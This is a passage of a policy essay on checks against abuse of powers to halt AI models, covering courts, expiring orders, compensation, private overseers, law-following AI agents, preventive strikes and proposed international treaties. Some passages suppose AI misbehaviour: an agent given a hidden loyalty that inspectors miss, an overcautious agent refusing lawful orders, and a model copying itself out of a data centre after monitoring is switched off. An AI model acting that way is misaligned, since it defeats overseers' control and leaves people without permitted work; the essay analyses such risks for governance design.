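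The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as his model, shows the risk of letting a company's own employees do the testing. The FAA let Boeing staff carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a congressional investigation later published, 39% of the responding employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

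The FAA delegated partly because it did not have enough engineers, and an AI agency would have the same problem. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new federal tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Anthropic's framework proposes that developers hire outside evaluators with no financial interest in them. Because a developer might look for the most lenient evaluator, the framework also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

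A proposal to assign AI evaluators at random could easily fail to become law, as a similar reform of credit ratings did. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies, but the final law only ordered a study, and banks continued to choose and pay the agencies.

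The testers also need protection from the official who makes the decision. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak job figures. If the director of a containment authority can dismiss the head of its laboratory the same way, the laboratory will soon produce the results the director wants. The chief tester should therefore be hard to remove, even though the director should be easy to remove. Competitors should be free to report flaws, as Amazon did in June, but should have no part in the official test or the decision.

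### The government's own models

For decades, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors judged the safety of their own nuclear weapons plants. Secrecy did not make the plants safer, and it kept the neighbours from learning about the dangers. In 1989 federal agents raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats near Denver, to look for environmental crimes. The contractor that ran it pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, and Congress that year allowed states to fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste laws.

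A government AI project with the same exemption could, like company A, keep working while officials stop everyone else. Anthropic's framework would not prevent this because it places its duties on companies. A law could require inspectors with security clearances to run the same tests on the government's models and report the results to a court and a legislative committee. If an agency then found a dangerous flaw in both B's model and the army's, it would have to restrict both or explain to the court or committee why it treated them differently.

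Amodei proposes a related limit on the government's use of AI, under which anyone facing a regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that action. Otherwise, an agency with a frontier model could produce so many arguments that a small developer's lawyers would need months to answer them. The right need not extend to dangerous abilities such as hacking, since the government doesn't need them to argue a licensing case.

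### Orders that run out

Since 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a recall of contaminated food. It must first ask the company to act voluntarily, and must offer a hearing within two days of an order. The agency issued its first mandatory recall order only in 2018, which suggests that companies usually comply with a request when the agency could follow it with an order.

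But a request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 leaves the company nothing to appeal. An authority should therefore have to make its requests in writing, and the days a developer spends complying should count towards any time limit. The measures can also escalate gradually, from blocking one kind of answer to withdrawing the model. For models already in use, Anthropic reserves restrictions for extreme cases.

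An expiry date achieves little if the official who issued the order can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than four decades. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end an emergency that President Trump had declared over the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Federal courts have a better rule for their own emergency orders. A restraining order that a judge grants without hearing the other side lapses within 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once. Similarly, the agency could be allowed to issue a containment order for up to 72 hours, and a judge would decide whether it could last longer.

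### A court that hears both sides

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and an owner who disagreed with the board had to sue. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the board had to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and prove its case there. Mark and Scher list the resulting protections for any licence that affects speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) would build these protections into any licensing of weights regardless. That is sensible, because the protections also suit decisions that have nothing to do with speech.

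Anthropic offers legislators a similar option, under which the agency could impose a remedy only by suing the developer. In an emergency, the agency could act immediately, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Judges may still approve nearly everything. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises secret surveillance in the United States, rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics call it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the figures don't show how many applications officials rewrite or withdraw after the court objects. In a three-month count that year, 24.4% of applications had changed substantially. Both sides may be right, because a court can improve the applications it sees and still have no way of knowing what officials left out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector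 general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved.

That court usually hears only the government, because telling the targets would defeat the purpose of watching them. This reason doesn't apply to a developer whose model has been shut off, since the developer already knows. Some of the evidence may have to stay secret, but a lawyer with a security clearance could see it and argue for the developer. The developer itself could see the rest and respond, and there is a precedent for this. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls won that procedural right, but it later settled and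 sold the wind farms.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

A separate body should judge each of the agency's orders afterwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, including any mistakes by the regulator, but cannot make rules or punish anyone. In 1974 Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department freely. Companies and agencies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. A similar board for AI could keep testing a stopped model in a closed environment, so it might learn more about false alarms than a prison can about the people it detains.

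Compensation would make those false alarms easier to bear, and American poultry farming shows how it affects behaviour. During outbreaks of bird flu, the Department of Agriculture pays farmers for the birds it orders them to kill, but not for birds that have already died of the disease. Farmers who report an infection quickly therefore receive more. The department paid some farms repeatedly, and since December 2024 it has required farms that have had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before receiving more compensation.

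An AI authority could likewise compensate a developer for a halt if its model proved harmless, unless the developer had been careless or had hidden something. The money should come from the general budget. If a halt costs a large developer $20 million a day and a start-up $50,000, an agency that paid out of its own funds would have a strong reason to halt only start-ups.

### Keeping rivals away from the assets

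In 1919 Francis Garvan, the US official in charge of seized enemy property, sold about 4,500 German chemical patents for less than $300,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new body whose shareholders were American chemical companies and whose president was Garvan himself. A later administration sued to undo the sale, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1926. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found in 2012 that American invention rose by about 20% in the fields where companies could license German patents. The country may have gained, but the people who controlled the seizure had also arranged for their friends to profit.

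If company A can buy B's chips or weights cheaply after a halt, A has a reason to accuse B. A law could bar a company from buying B's assets for, say, two years if it complained about B, advised the agency or supplied the tests. The law could not reasonably stop B's engineers and customers from leaving for competitors, so A would still gain something. Keeping halt orders short limits that gain more than any ban on asset sales.

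Such a bar may also fail under pressure. American law generally forbids a bank from buying another if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it makes an exception for failing banks. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase, already above the limit, bought the failing First Republic. If an AI developer were near bankruptcy, regulators would face the same argument for letting the largest company rescue it.

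### Private overseers instead of one agency

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator can resist pressure. He expects lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups threatened by AI to lobby it as hard as the AI companies do. He also thinks an agency would be slow to adopt the AI tools it needed. (He wrote this before his time as a White House adviser.)

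Under his proposal, a public commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that its users caused with the model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage lax bodies, the commission could revoke a body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its legal protection. The commission could not make broad rules of its own.

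This scheme would be hard to use against developers, because a developer at odds with one body could move to another, and a politician would have to influence several bodies at once. But the scheme is voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. The penalty for a lax body may also be too broad to use. If four of the six leading developers had chosen the same body, the commission would hesitate to remove protection from all four because of one bad audit.

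| | Executive order of June 2026 | Anthropic's framework | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The president's order | A law | A law |
| Who tests | The NSA, with classified tests | Outside evaluators, later perhaps an agency | Competing private bodies |
| Who can stop a model | Formally nobody | An agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody |
| Main protection against abuse | Participation is voluntary | Listed grounds, equal treatment, fast review | Choice between overseers |
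| Main weakness | No criteria for "trusted partners" | Legislators may leave the protections out | A reckless developer need not join |

The lack of criteria for "trusted partners" is already affecting companies' behaviour. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being selected. The order also has the government design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group.

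Anthropic's two documents differ on whether protections against political favoritism are required. Amodei writes that there "must be protective measures against political favoritism", whereas the framework lists such measures as options that legislators can "mix and match" with the remedies. A legislature could follow the framework and adopt the power to block models but leave out the court. OpenAI's plan, in which evaluators cannot block a release, would be harder to abuse but less useful against a reckless developer.

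### When AI systems do the enforcing

An authority may soon use AI to watch data centres and cut off a developer's access to chips, leaving no human official who might refuse an illegal order. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. The law could place duties on such agents without giving them rights. The article calls agents that obey regardless of the law "AI henchmen" and considers them especially dangerous in government.

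Suppose the agency uses an AI agent to block B's model. Before acting, the agent would check that the director had signed an order, that the order covered this model, and that no court had suspended the order. If the director told the agent after 72 hours to keep the model blocked, it would check for a judge's extension, find none and restore access. A human employee might do the same, but would have to worry about being fired.

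The law is not always clear. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about closely related measures against Anthropic. An AI agent cannot settle such a dispute by reading the law more carefully, and if it follows the government's lawyers, it offers little protection from the government. The government could also retrain the agent, or a developer could give it a hidden loyalty that inspectors would miss. An overly cautious agent might refuse a lawful order during a real emergency.

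The method is most convincing for simple questions, such as whether an order has expired. Ordinary software could handle that by restoring access at a set time. For autonomous weapons, Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch", training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. An off switch can work even if the training has failed.

### A 72-hour order, step by step

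Suppose company B has released a model that earns $20 million a day, and the law contains all the safeguards described so far.

| Time | Step | Abuse it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | An outside evaluator reports that the model helped testers plan the production of a dangerous virus. | Acting on an official's hunch |
| 14:00 | The government's laboratory repeats the test on B's model and on comparable ones, including the government's own. | A false complaint; picking on one company |
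| 15:00 | The agency asks B in writing to block such answers. B refuses, saying they are in textbooks. | Pressure that leaves no record |
| 18:00 | The director orders B to block answers about viruses for 72 hours and publishes the reasons. B's cleared lawyer receives the full results. | An order broader than the danger; secret evidence |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | A judge hears the agency, B and an independent biologist. | Approval after hearing one side |
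| Thursday, 18:00 | The block ends, unless the judge has extended it for up to 14 days. | Quiet renewal |
| Within 90 days | A separate board publishes its review and decides on compensation. | Burying a mistake |

If questions about viruses bring in a tenth of the model's revenue, the three days cost B $6 million. Withdrawing the whole model for the same period would cost $60 million. If the feared loss is $100 billion, the stopping rule from the previous section would justify the narrow order once the risk reaches about 0.006%, and the full withdrawal at about 0.06%. The judge should therefore ask for stronger evidence before approving a longer or broader order.

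If A's model gives the same answers, the agency has to send A the same order, and the gap between the two companies stays as it was. If only B's model fails, B falls behind by three days at most, and probably less, because its engineers can keep working.

If the director's real aim were to punish B's chief executive for criticising the president, he would need an evaluator to report a danger, the laboratory to confirm it, and the judge to miss that other models gave the same answers. If he got all three, he would block one kind of answer for three days. He might try again the following week with a new complaint, so the law should count the days of all orders against B together.

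The design depends most on the laboratory. If its staff are loyal to the director and the tests are classified, the judge may see a convincing result that is false. The independent biologist should therefore be able to run the test as well as read about it. The design also takes ten hours to stop a dangerous model, which may be too long for a hacking tool that attackers are already using. For such cases, the law could let the director sign first and give the laboratory 24 hours to confirm the danger. None of this would help if B had published the weights.

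### Is review too slow?

Courts and review boards can act quickly when they have to. In June 1971 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later. If the FAA grounds an airline in an emergency, the airline can ask the National Transportation Safety Board to decide within five days whether the emergency is real.

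Writing the rules takes much longer. Mark and Scher calculate that a White House office may take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public often has another 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need a further 90-day review. That is as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Asking ten or more developers the same questions requires a separate approval, which can take more than 200 days. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, they could pass today's frontier before a rule about it is finished.

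Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. That would avoid the delay, but small developers would lose their chance to object to a rule that favoured large ones. As a compromise, the agency could start using a new test at once and let it lapse after six months unless it had gone through public comment.

A quick first decision can also be the only one a developer gets. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the ban. A 72-hour order will usually expire before an appeal is decided. The law should let the appeal continue after the order expires, so that the next developer knows whether such orders are lawful.

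### Would judges defer to the government?

Judges often defer on national security. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American licences, although the pilots had not seen the classified evidence against them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to groups on its terrorist list. Mark and Scher find the *Holder* decision encouraging for AI regulation, because the government did not have to prove that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. But if the government does not have to prove an imminent threat, a developer would also find it harder to challenge a mistaken order.

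Judges have also stopped presidents during wars, as in the steel mills and Pentagon Papers cases. In both, several justices stressed that Congress had not authorised the government's actions, whereas in *Holder* Congress had passed a law covering the conduct. If that difference explains much of the courts' record, a containment statute will make judges more deferential than they would be without one. The statute's wording would then matter a great deal, as it did when the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation of Anthropic by reading "manipulate" broadly. Judges are better at checking whether someone ran a test than at assessing how dangerous a virus is, which is a good reason to base orders on the first kind of fact wherever possible.

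### Could the government remove the safeguards?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the collection of Americans' telephone records, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. A president could do the same to an AI review board without repealing the law that created it. A government that ignored the courts could also ignore the other safeguards.

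Safeguards are harder to remove if they don't all depend on the same government. Anthropic's framework would let American states keep their own AI laws unless Congress passes a strong federal one. It would also protect employees who report wrongdoing and give outside evaluators broad freedom to publish their concerns. A president who dismissed the federal testers would still face state attorneys general and the published results of outside evaluators. That makes abuse more visible, although it may not stop it.

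Congress can also make the power depend on the safeguards. For example, the law could make orders invalid whenever the review board lacks a quorum, so a president who emptied the board would lose the power to stop developers. Someone would still have to enforce that rule, but cloud companies could refuse to act on an invalid order, and a judge could easily determine whether the board had a quorum.

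The law could also set the whole authority to expire unless Congress renewed it. The part of the Patriot Act that the government had used to collect telephone records lapsed this way in March 2020. A containment law with a five-year limit might lapse during a political deadlock, even if the danger from AI were growing. But a government that wanted to keep the power would have to win a vote in Congress, rather than just block a repeal as it could under a permanent law.

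## Could an international body hold the power more safely?

A court and an expiry date can restrain a government at home, but the government can still decide for itself whether its foreign rivals are reckless. An international body could make that decision instead. Its members have different interests, so a false accusation that helps one member will usually hurt another, which then has a reason to ask for the evidence.

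The problem with a global authority is that nobody can escape it. After the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, the Church forbade the publication of his works. He had his last great book on physics printed in 1638 in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic. If one state or one company's friends captured a worldwide containment authority, they could stop a developer everywhere, leaving no place like Leiden where the work could continue. Caplan's world government without free neighbours is the extreme case. But a careless developer could also finish a dangerous training run in any country outside the authority's reach.

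International bodies make mistakes about individuals. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or challenge it before any UN court. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Union had violated his rights by carrying out the order without letting him respond, and in 2012 the committee removed him from the list. Kadi got a hearing because the UN depended on other institutions to freeze his assets, and one of them, the European Union, had judges who could object. If an AI authority could enforce its own decisions, no one could block them by refusing to cooperate.

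### Approval before action, review afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed a procedure for the hardest case, military force. They wrote the paper in the months after the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. They define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither under way nor imminent. They think it can be justified, but only if both the states that call for it and the states that oppose it are held accountable for what they said.

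A state that wants to act would first sign a contract with a varied group of other states, agreeing to an impartial review afterwards. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council approved and the state went ahead, the reviewers would check whether its claims had been accurate and whether it had used more force than necessary. A state that had misled the Council or gone too far would face penalties. States that had opposed the action would also be penalized if the review went against them, because otherwise a government could block a justified action without consequences.

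Powerful states might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that they deposit the money beforehand, an arrangement the United States and Iran used to settle the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member of the Council might also veto the reviewers' findings about itself. The Council could prevent this by deciding in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural. Procedural votes pass with the support of nine of the fifteen members and cannot be vetoed.

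If the Council is deadlocked, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own checks before and after the action. This is the most disputed part of the scheme. The political scientist Inis Claude had compared the veto to an electrical fuse, because it is safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A strike on a Chinese data centre over China's veto would be a good example of what the veto is meant to prevent. Buchanan and Keohane later grew sceptical of the coalition, partly because China and Russia would probably see it as a military alliance against them. They came to prefer agreements in which a fragile democracy consents in advance to intervention on its own territory.

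### A strike on a data centre

Suppose state X says that a data centre in state Y is six weeks from completing a model that Y will be unable to control, and asks the Council to approve a missile strike. Under Buchanan and Keohane's procedure, X would have to make claims that reviewers could check later, such as that the training run is above a certain size, that Y's engineers have switched off their monitoring, or that an earlier version copied itself outside the data centre. A claim that the model would have killed millions would not qualify, because nobody could confirm it even after the strike. The reviewers could therefore punish X for lying about the facts, but would struggle to punish it for a bad forecast.

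In Iraq the invaders could at least look for the weapons, but a missile strike by X would destroy Y's chips and perhaps the only copy of its model, along with much of the evidence that could disprove X's claims. The contract should therefore require X to give its intelligence to the reviewers before the strike. If Y's model was harmless, Y would have good reason to give the reviewers a backup copy, although it might refuse because the model contained military secrets.

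Six weeks is also long enough for X to try something milder than missiles. If Y lets inspectors in or pauses the run while they work, X has a much weaker case for a strike.

A deposit large enough to compensate Y may not deter X. If the strike destroys property worth $20 billion, X has deposited that amount, and wrecking Y's project brings X's companies $50 billion in extra sales, then X comes out $30 billion ahead even if the review is certain to go against it. A better penalty would make X's own developers stop for as long as the strike delayed Y's. By the earlier formula, that would return the gap between them to what it was before the strike.

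The penalties are less effective at deterring states from wrongly blocking a strike than at deterring false alarms, especially when the threat is human extinction. Victims of a cyberattack can collect damages from the government that used its veto, but after extinction nobody would be left to collect them.

The philosopher Steven Lee objects that no procedure can make up for a missing moral argument. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), he says that anyone who defends a preventive attack must show how the target became liable to attack for aggression that is only expected. He thinks Buchanan and Keohane don't show this. One possible answer is that courts can convict people of conspiracy when they have agreed on a murder but not yet attempted it.

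A reckless developer may be easier to blame than a state that is merely expected to start a war. Like a drunk driver, it is already exposing other people to danger, even if it hasn't harmed anyone. But this holds only if the danger is real, which is what X and Y disagree about. The developer's recklessness also doesn't make a technician on the night shift liable to be killed. X could reduce the risk to staff by giving a warning and time to evacuate, provided that Y couldn't use the time to move the model.

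### The right to rule

Even a careful procedure needs a body that other countries have reason to obey. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and that its members have a reason to comply whether or not they like a particular rule. They distinguish legitimacy from popularity, since people can be wrong about an institution.

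A legitimate institution can be less than fully just. Governments disagree about what justice requires, so if each of them supported only institutions that met its own ideal, there would be none. Nor is it enough that states have consented, because many governments don't represent their people and violate their rights. Buchanan and Keohane ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, and then for the following:

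- the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights;
- it does more good than its members could achieve without it;
- its conduct roughly matches its stated aims and procedures;
- it gives out reliable information, and is open enough for outsiders to challenge its aims and get them revised.

An institution can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and its claim to obedience is stronger the better it meets them.

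The Security Council would have both strengths and weaknesses as the judge of X's request. It could approve a strike in Brazil but never one in the United States or China, because both have a veto. Those two countries build most AI, so the Council would fall well short of its stated aim of protecting everyone from reckless AI. It also negotiates in private, and no court can review its decisions. But without the Council, X might attack without asking anyone, so having it may still be better than not having it. Y therefore has a fairly good reason to accept inspectors sent by the Council, but a much weaker one to accept missiles that the Council approved on secret evidence.

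### Who gives up its advantage first?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and had about nine. On 14 June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority's inspectors could go wherever they needed to. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only after the system of control was working. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

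Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then agree on controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

Each government had proposed the order of steps that was safe for itself. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union show foreign inspectors its mines and factories while the Americans could still bomb them. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own, as it in fact was. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

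Historians still disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement, so a better sequence might have failed too. But anyone drafting a treaty on AI will face the same sequencing problem. Suppose country A has 100,000 AI chips and country B has 60,000, and both agree to move them into monitored buildings. If A moves all of its chips first, B will for a time have 60,000 unmonitored chips while A has none. If they each move a tenth at a time, cheating can put either side ahead by only one step, which is 10,000 chips for A or 6,000 for B. That makes cheating less tempting and gives the other side time to notice it.

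Knowledge is harder than chips to give up a tenth at a time, because A's researchers will still remember how they trained their best model after A has handed over its chips. Moving in small steps also leaves open who may punish a country that stops halfway.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed current plan for a global containment authority comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would stop the development of stronger general AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Existing models could stay in use.

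The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is fewer than some models on the market in 2025 had needed. Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into monitored buildings. At the rate used earlier, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The treaty would also forbid research that makes AI more capable or easier to train, since better methods would otherwise make the limits useless.

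An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty, while other treaty members could only make recommendations.

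The limits would apply to all developers, including American and Chinese ones, and to government projects as well as companies. This is an advantage over letting company A carry on while B stopped, because neither enforcer could use the halt to build something stronger. Enforcement is less equal. A country that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But that decision needs consensus, so either superpower can block an inspection of itself. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would still watch each other, helped by informants to whom the treaty promises protection and asylum.

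Developers in third countries would have no such veto. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and the technical body would pass what it learned to both governments. Either inspector could delay the model to protect a company at home. The treaty's exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology, reduce this problem, but the two superpowers can veto exceptions too.

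If milder measures such as sanctions fail, any member may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military attacks, against a project aimed at superintelligence. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Unlike Buchanan and Keohane's procedure, the draft doesn't require anyone's approval first. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. The draft suggests that the Council needs consensus to condemn an attack, in which case the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

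The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues lets a member leave with 12 months' notice. But the member first has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other states may still attack it if it later works towards superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and allowed North Korea to leave with its nuclear facilities intact. The proposed treaty closes that gap, but it also means that no member can really escape its restrictions by leaving.

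Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. That is a good argument for preventing superintelligence, if it is near, but a weaker one for giving two governments a permanent veto over everyone else's computing. A larger Council with an impartial review would address the same danger. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members on the Council, but acknowledge that the political will for any such treaty does not yet exist.

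### One shared project, mostly American

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that countries build AGI together instead of forbidding it. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that created the first global network of communications satellites. It would give other countries real influence over a few important decisions and leave the rest to the United States, so that the United States has a reason to join.

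The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that divides the shares as follows:

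| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and companies | 23% |

Votes are in proportion to shares, and an ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could make one alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to enforce the rules, need two-thirds. The United States could reach that with the support of all eight other founders, which would bring the combined vote to exactly 67%. All the other shareholders together have only 48%, so they could never outvote the United States, or enforce the rules against it without its agreement.

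The draft treaty has a gap. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought all 23% on sale and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to take even major decisions alone. In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the treaty text omits that condition.

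Other safeguards don't depend on votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. This is a version of the joint consent that Bostrom suggested for surveillance. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. This resembles the advance consent that Buchanan and Keohane came to favour, since each country would agree beforehand to let others shut down machines on its soil. But if any founder could use a switch alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the annual chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 17%. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and mentions a variant in which each country could destroy only its own chips.

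Countries outside the project would share in its profits if they kept to the limit on training and did not attack members. Those that broke these conditions would lose all trade related to AI. The draft has no clause on leaving. It sets up an interim arrangement, and a permanent one would follow within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

Intelsat gives some reason to trust such a promise. The United States began in 1964 with about 61% of the votes, and its share fell as other countries joined and a permanent agreement replaced the interim one. But owning most of a satellite network did not let anyone ignore the other members, whereas a country that controlled AGI might not need to renegotiate and could turn the project into the de facto world government that Forethought describes elsewhere.

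A monopoly is part of the plan, because a project without competitors could slow down at the dangerous moments. Forethought tells American readers that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". It still prefers the plan to a purely American project, since allies would demand checks that a single government might not impose on itself. Forethought is unsure whether the plan is better than well-regulated private companies, and has become more hesitant since first writing the note.

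### The Manchester Compact

Only the mildest of the three designs has come from a government. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to negotiate in 2027 while it chairs the G20, a forum of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), countries would agree that people should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. They would also agree that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

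The announcement doesn't mention an enforcement body, penalties or a way to stop a developer that refuses to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion and has offered to test companies' models. The G20 normally works by consensus and has no inspectors. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China, and either could weaken the text before agreeing to it.

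| | MIRI's draft treaty | Forethought's project | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Members, with 52% of votes for the United States | G20 governments, if they agree |
| Who is exempt | Nobody from the limits; the two superpowers can block action against themselves | The project itself; members cannot outvote the United States | Not settled |
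| How violations come to light | Chip tracking, inspectors, spies and informants | Oversight of members' training, with few details | Companies' reports and independent experts |
| How a member leaves | 12 months' notice, after giving up its large clusters | No exit clause | Not settled |
| Coercive power | Orders to pause or give up chips; members may use force | Refusal of training runs, loss of AI trade, perhaps kill switches | None announced |

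MIRI's treaty would create the strongest power, but its technical body would have no soldiers. The armed forces would belong to the member states, so a government could refuse to join an attack it thought unjustified, but it could not stop another government from attacking. Forethought's project would itself have more power than that body, because it would own the best models and could withhold them.

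The compact could not entrench anyone or stop a reckless developer. But it could make a later decision to use force less arbitrary by giving governments a common test and an agreed way to report incidents before they accuse one another. The standards would bind a developer in Britain only if Parliament wrote them into law, and according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants the international agreement first.
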